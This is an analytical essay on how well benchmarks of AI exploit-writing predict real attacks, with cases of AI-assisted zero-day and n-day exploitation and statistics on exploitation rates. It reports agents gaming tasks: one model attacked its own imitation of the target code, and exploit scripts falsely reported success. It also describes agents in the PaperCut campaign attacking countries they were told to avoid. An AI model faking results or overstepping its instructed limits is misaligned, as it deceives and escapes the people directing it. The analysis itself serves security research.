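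Attackers can have more exploits to choose from even when the acceptance rate falls. Peterson's team had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups from all sources in 2026 by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be around 28,000. If the number from GitHub grew at the same rate as the total, the number of genuine exploits there would still rise by about a fifth.

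The flaws attackers use most have the most public exploit code. *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, an article on VulnCheck's findings, reports that each of the 50 most important exploited flaws in the company's report had at least 20 working public exploits, though this may have been a condition for making the list. For these flaws, a benchmark that blocks public code sets a harder task than attackers face. But VulnCheck reports that about a third of the 2025 CVEs used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so somebody had written private exploits for them.

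Fake exploits waste an attacker's time and can be dangerous to run. Xakep's *Малварь ChocoPoC распространяется под видом фальшивых эксплоитов* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, describes at least seven GitHub repositories that installed password-stealing software on the computers of people who ran the supposed exploits. One was presented as an exploit for the FortiWeb path traversal. The campaign targeted security researchers, but a careless criminal could be infected too.

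AI agents that write exploits can also produce fake ones without anyone intending it. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to attack a program for unpacking archives but instead wrote its own imitation of the faulty code and attacked that. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) checked exploit scripts published alongside research on AI agents and found that 58 of 102 contained a different CVE number from the one they were supposed to demonstrate. In seven of 19 control tests, the scripts' built-in checks reported a success that hadn't happened. Such a script may appear to work in a container but do nothing to a live target.

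### Limits on time and on the choice of flaw

ExploitGym's two-hour limit stopped GPT-5.5 on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, though some of those runs would have failed anyway. *FORGE* cites similar evidence from CVE-GENIE, a system that rebuilds vulnerable software and then reproduces the flaw. CVE-GENIE reproduced 51% of 841 CVEs, and limits on time or cost caused nearly half of its failures (198 of about 412).

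Another 110 of CVE-GENIE's failures happened because it couldn't set up the software, which the owner of a live target has already done. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found that agents handled flaws in simple libraries well but consistently failed on services that had several components and required a login. Part of that difficulty would disappear on a live target, though an attacker who wants a private copy for practice would still have to build one.

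Benchmarks also restrict which attacks count. *CVE-Bench* forbids agents from guessing passwords by brute force or attacking anything except the assigned website. ExploitGym counts only exploits of the assigned flaw, and GPT-5.5's total would have been 75% higher without that rule. That gain comes from choosing among the flaws in a single program, while a real attacker can choose among all the programs a company runs.

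### One target or a hundred

Real attackers can usually try more than one target as well. Suppose an exploit has a 5% chance of working on any given target, and the result on one target tells us nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in 100 targets is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The same exploit would fail 19 times out of 20 against a single assigned target, but an attacker who needs only one victim and doesn't care which would almost always succeed.

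The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they often have a common cause. If the exploit contains a mistake, it fails everywhere. If a hundred servers belong to one company that updates them all at once, either all have the flaw or none do. Once a firewall maker adds a rule that blocks the exploit, the exploit fails against every customer who installs it.

Let q be the chance that the exploit works at all, and p the chance that it succeeds on each target if it does work. The chance of at least one success in 100 targets is then q × (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰). In every row of the table below, the average chance of success per target is 5%, so the attacker can expect five successes.

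| Chance the exploit works at all (q) | Chance per target if it does (p) | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 100% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the attacker breaks into all 100 targets one time in twenty and otherwise into none, so trying more targets doesn't raise the chance of breaking into at least one.

The experiments suggest that attempts often fail for the same reasons. In Liu and colleagues' firewall tests, seven models made up to 105 attempts between them, and all failed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, that would happen only about 0.5% of the time, so either the chance was far below 5% or the attempts had shared causes of failure. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 tasks in common. If their successes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 21. A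 second model therefore helps less than an independent attempt would, although GPT-5.5 solved 29 tasks that Mythos Preview didn't.

How far the 99.4% figure applies depends on why most targets resist. Suppose an exploit works on every unpatched machine, and 5% of machines are unpatched. If the machines belong to 100 unrelated organisations, their owners mostly decide separately when to update, and the figure is roughly right. A criminal who scans the internet for a known flaw is in this situation. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry has far fewer machines to try, and one administrator may decide when all of them are updated.

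A benchmark score of 5% means that the agent exploited one flaw in twenty, each on its own copy of the software, so the score can't be used in this formula as the chance of success per target. The exploit for that one flaw may work on nearly every vulnerable machine, while the agent might fail to exploit the other nineteen however many machines it tried. A mass attacker could gain more from one working exploit for widely used, poorly patched software than from a dozen for programs that hardly anyone runs.

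## What attackers have exploited with AI help

If simple benchmark tasks resemble real attacks, attackers' first successes with AI should mostly involve n-days and simple or logical flaws, which agents handle best in tests. A series of AI-written exploits for phones or browsers would be evidence against this. The record so far covers only a few months. Google's incident-response unit Mandiant wrote in March 2026 that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Since then, researchers have described three cases in enough detail to compare with the prediction.

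### A zero-day that criminals planned to use

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes someone developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a script that bypasses two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web page. Google doesn't name the tool. To use the exploit, an attacker must already have a valid username and password.

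The flaw is a logic error. A developer had hard-coded an assumption about what to trust, and it contradicted the tool's rule requiring a second authentication factor. Google thinks language models are good at noticing such contradictions because they can infer what the developer intended. Fuzzing is poorly suited to finding them because they don't crash the program.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published reasons concern the script's style, which included textbook formatting, detailed help menus, many explanatory comments and an invented CVSS score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weak evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model for the code.

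It is also unclear whether anyone used the exploit successfully. Criminals had planned a mass attack, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. Neither account mentions any victims.

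This case fits half of the prediction, because it involved a simple type of flaw that was not yet public. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, suggests why criminals would want a zero-day. He says in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that extortion makes it hard for criminals to use one for long, so their best option is to attack many targets quickly.

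*CVE-Bench* would probably have excluded the flaw, because a vulnerability that requires an account usually falls below the benchmark's severity threshold.

### Hundreds of agents and a print server

The best-documented case involves PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) describes two flaws, one in access control (CVE-2026-81578) and one in how the program loads code for database connections (CVE-2026-82078). Together, they let an attacker bypass the login and run code on the server. Attackers exploited both as zero-days before PaperCut's first warning on 27 August 2026, and PaperCut released emergency patches the next day. Nobody has reported whether the attackers used AI.

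A second campaign began after the patches, when the flaws were n-days. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* dates its first victim to 31 August. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, found that the attacker had built a private copy of the vulnerable software and used AI agents to develop and test exploits on it. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a victim's server in under four hours. The agents then broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026).

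Clubic reports that the attacker still set the agents' goals and limits and decided what to do with each break-in. At some compromised organisations, the agents did nothing further for days while they waited for instructions. The agents also attacked organisations in countries the attacker had told them to avoid. They gained administrator control of the wider network at 12 of the 395 organisations (3%), but nobody has reported how often they tried.

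The campaign closely matches the prediction, since the flaws were public and neither was memory corruption. But it doesn't show how much the agents could have worked out alone. By 31 August, Rapid7 had published a technical overview of both flaws, and Hindustan Times says security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day of disclosure. The PaperCut attacker could have started from such material, which benchmarks like ExploitGym try to keep from agents.

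The attack was harder in one respect than a typical *CVE-Bench* task, because the agents had to use two flaws in sequence. The attacker succeeded with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running inside OpenAI's Codex software, so the newest American models' high scores on V8 bugs are barely relevant to this attack.

### From a patch to an attack without a person

In November 2026, Google described a system called exploit_agent, which it had found on a server left exposed to the internet. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw the patch fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as saying that it had not previously seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop".

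"Discovery" here means working out what a patch fixed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. According to Google, as reported by Hindustan Times, finding a zero-day requires searching a whole program, while an AI system working on an n-day only has to read the old code, the new code and the vendor's notes.

There is less evidence that exploit_agent succeeded than about how it was designed. Its server held data stolen from victims, but also scripts for guessing passwords, so the attacker may have got in without an exploit. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google doesn't say how many victims there were or establish that an AI-written exploit led to the theft. A note in the system's configuration calls it a "pilot".

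Other attackers use ready-made kits that security testers wrote to test their clients' systems. Help Net Security says these kits can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities. The FBI warned that one of them, ARTEX, lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. Neither source breaks down the vulnerabilities these attackers exploited, so these many incidents provide little information about difficulty. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Hultquist says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", with greater speed and scale.

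State groups have broader interests. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and check exploits for them, which is n-day work. But another group, UNC2814, was looking for flaws in router software and asked Google's Gemini to act as an expert on C and C++ programs, where memory corruption is common. Google doesn't say whether UNC2814 found anything.

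### Google's n-day hypothesis

A handful of cases can't show whether AI has changed the overall mix of attacks. According to TechRadar, a broader analysis by Google in September 2026 suggests that n-days account for most of this year's growth in exploited vulnerabilities, and that AI may be one reason.

The first part of this is only just true. In Google's monthly averages, n-days make up 4.5 of the 7.5 exploited flaws added since 2025 (60%). If we use Google's full counts, with 90 zero-days for 2025, the n-days' share of the growth falls to about half. But n-days clearly grew faster than zero-days in proportional terms.

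The second part, about AI, is a hypothesis. Google's counts cover which flaws attackers exploited, not which tools they used. Help Net Security reports that the number of CVEs published each month doubled between January and August, so attackers also had far more n-days to choose from. That could have increased the number of exploited n-days even if no attacker had used AI.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted by ITPro, suggests two possible explanations for the slower growth in zero-days: AI isn't yet good enough to find important ones on a large scale, or governments and exploit brokers are finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely. A third possibility is that attackers don't need more zero-days while so many machines remain unpatched.

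VulnCheck's data seem to conflict with Google's hypothesis. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, about the same as the 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. (The earlier figures presumably also cover half-years, since VulnCheck's data for all of 2025 include 336 such flaws.) If AI were producing many more exploits for new flaws, this number should have gone up.

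But the total combines flaws that attackers exploited by the day of publication with flaws they exploited in the following month. Only the second group tests the idea that attackers are using AI to turn published information into exploits. The table separates the two groups and uses half of VulnCheck's 2025 total for comparison.

| First evidence of exploitation | Half-year average, 2025 | First half of 2026 |
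|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 40 | 75 |
| Total within 31 days | 168 | 191 |

The number of flaws exploited in the month after publication nearly doubled. This is some evidence for Google's hypothesis, but a change in record-keeping could produce the same pattern. If someone publishes a CVE sooner, an attack that would have come before publication can fall in the month after it. VulnCheck has been assigning more CVE numbers itself, including 34 of the 495 flaws in its half-year count. The comparison also uses an average for 2025, which may have been an uneven year. If VulnCheck's figure of 194 refers to the first half of 2025, there were only about 142 in the second half.

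VulnCheck's data also end in June, before the PaperCut campaign and before the first ARTEX attacks reported by the FBI in August, so they would not show any effect of those newer tools on early exploitation.

### Flaws that AI found

The person who finds a flaw usually isn't the one who exploits it, so attacks on AI-discovered vulnerabilities don't necessarily involve AI, though people often cite them as evidence of AI-assisted attacks. An AI research agent from Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731, a command injection in BeyondTrust's remote support and privileged access products. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven days. None of this shows that the attackers used AI. A command injection that needs no login is easy to exploit by hand once its details are public, and attackers were exploiting such flaws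 within days before AI agents existed.

The BeyondTrust case shows that an AI agent could find a simple flaw in a widely used commercial product and that attackers wanted the flaw. That supports the relevance of benchmarks' zero-day settings, where an agent has to find the flaw itself. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

VulnCheck examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed exploitation of 14 (1.3%). The list combines a VulnCheck researcher's record of flaws credited to Anthropic with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). VulnCheck's rate for vulnerabilities in general is 1.4%, so AI-found flaws don't appear to be unusually attractive to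 attackers.

That comparison is rough. Only 14 of the 1,061 flaws were exploited, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. The 1.3% is also a share of a fixed list, while the general rate includes attacks on older flaws. Attackers may exploit more of the 1,061 later. One possible reason is that half of the flaws Google identified as AI-discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of others. Google thinks this is largely because of where researchers point their agents, according to Help Net Security.

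### How far three cases can go

The PaperCut campaign is only one case, but it is strong evidence that attackers can use AI agents to exploit known, fairly simple flaws outside a laboratory. It also suggests that benchmarks of simple n-days are relevant to real attacks.

The three cases are much weaker evidence that AI has pushed attackers towards simple flaws. None is reported to have involved memory corruption, but that could be chance. Memory corruption has a 31% share of MITRE's top ten for exploited flaws. If attackers using AI chose flaws in the same proportions, three random cases would include no memory corruption about a third of the time (0.69³ = 33%). Even if half of all AI-assisted exploits involved memory corruption, three random cases would include none one time in eight. So attackers may prefer simple flaws when they use AI, or they may have changed only their tools.

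The cases aren't a random sample either. Google recognised the May exploit from comments that a careful criminal would have deleted, and found exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed. The PaperCut attacker broke into hundreds of organisations, which is hard to do unnoticed. According to Help Net Security, Google observed that attack frameworks currently give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

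A government team that used AI to develop a phone exploit would probably remove traces of the AI's help and use the exploit against only a few targets. If UNC2814's questions about router software led to a working exploit, it might stay unknown for years, as the zero-days in RAND's study did. Its code might also show no sign that a model had helped.
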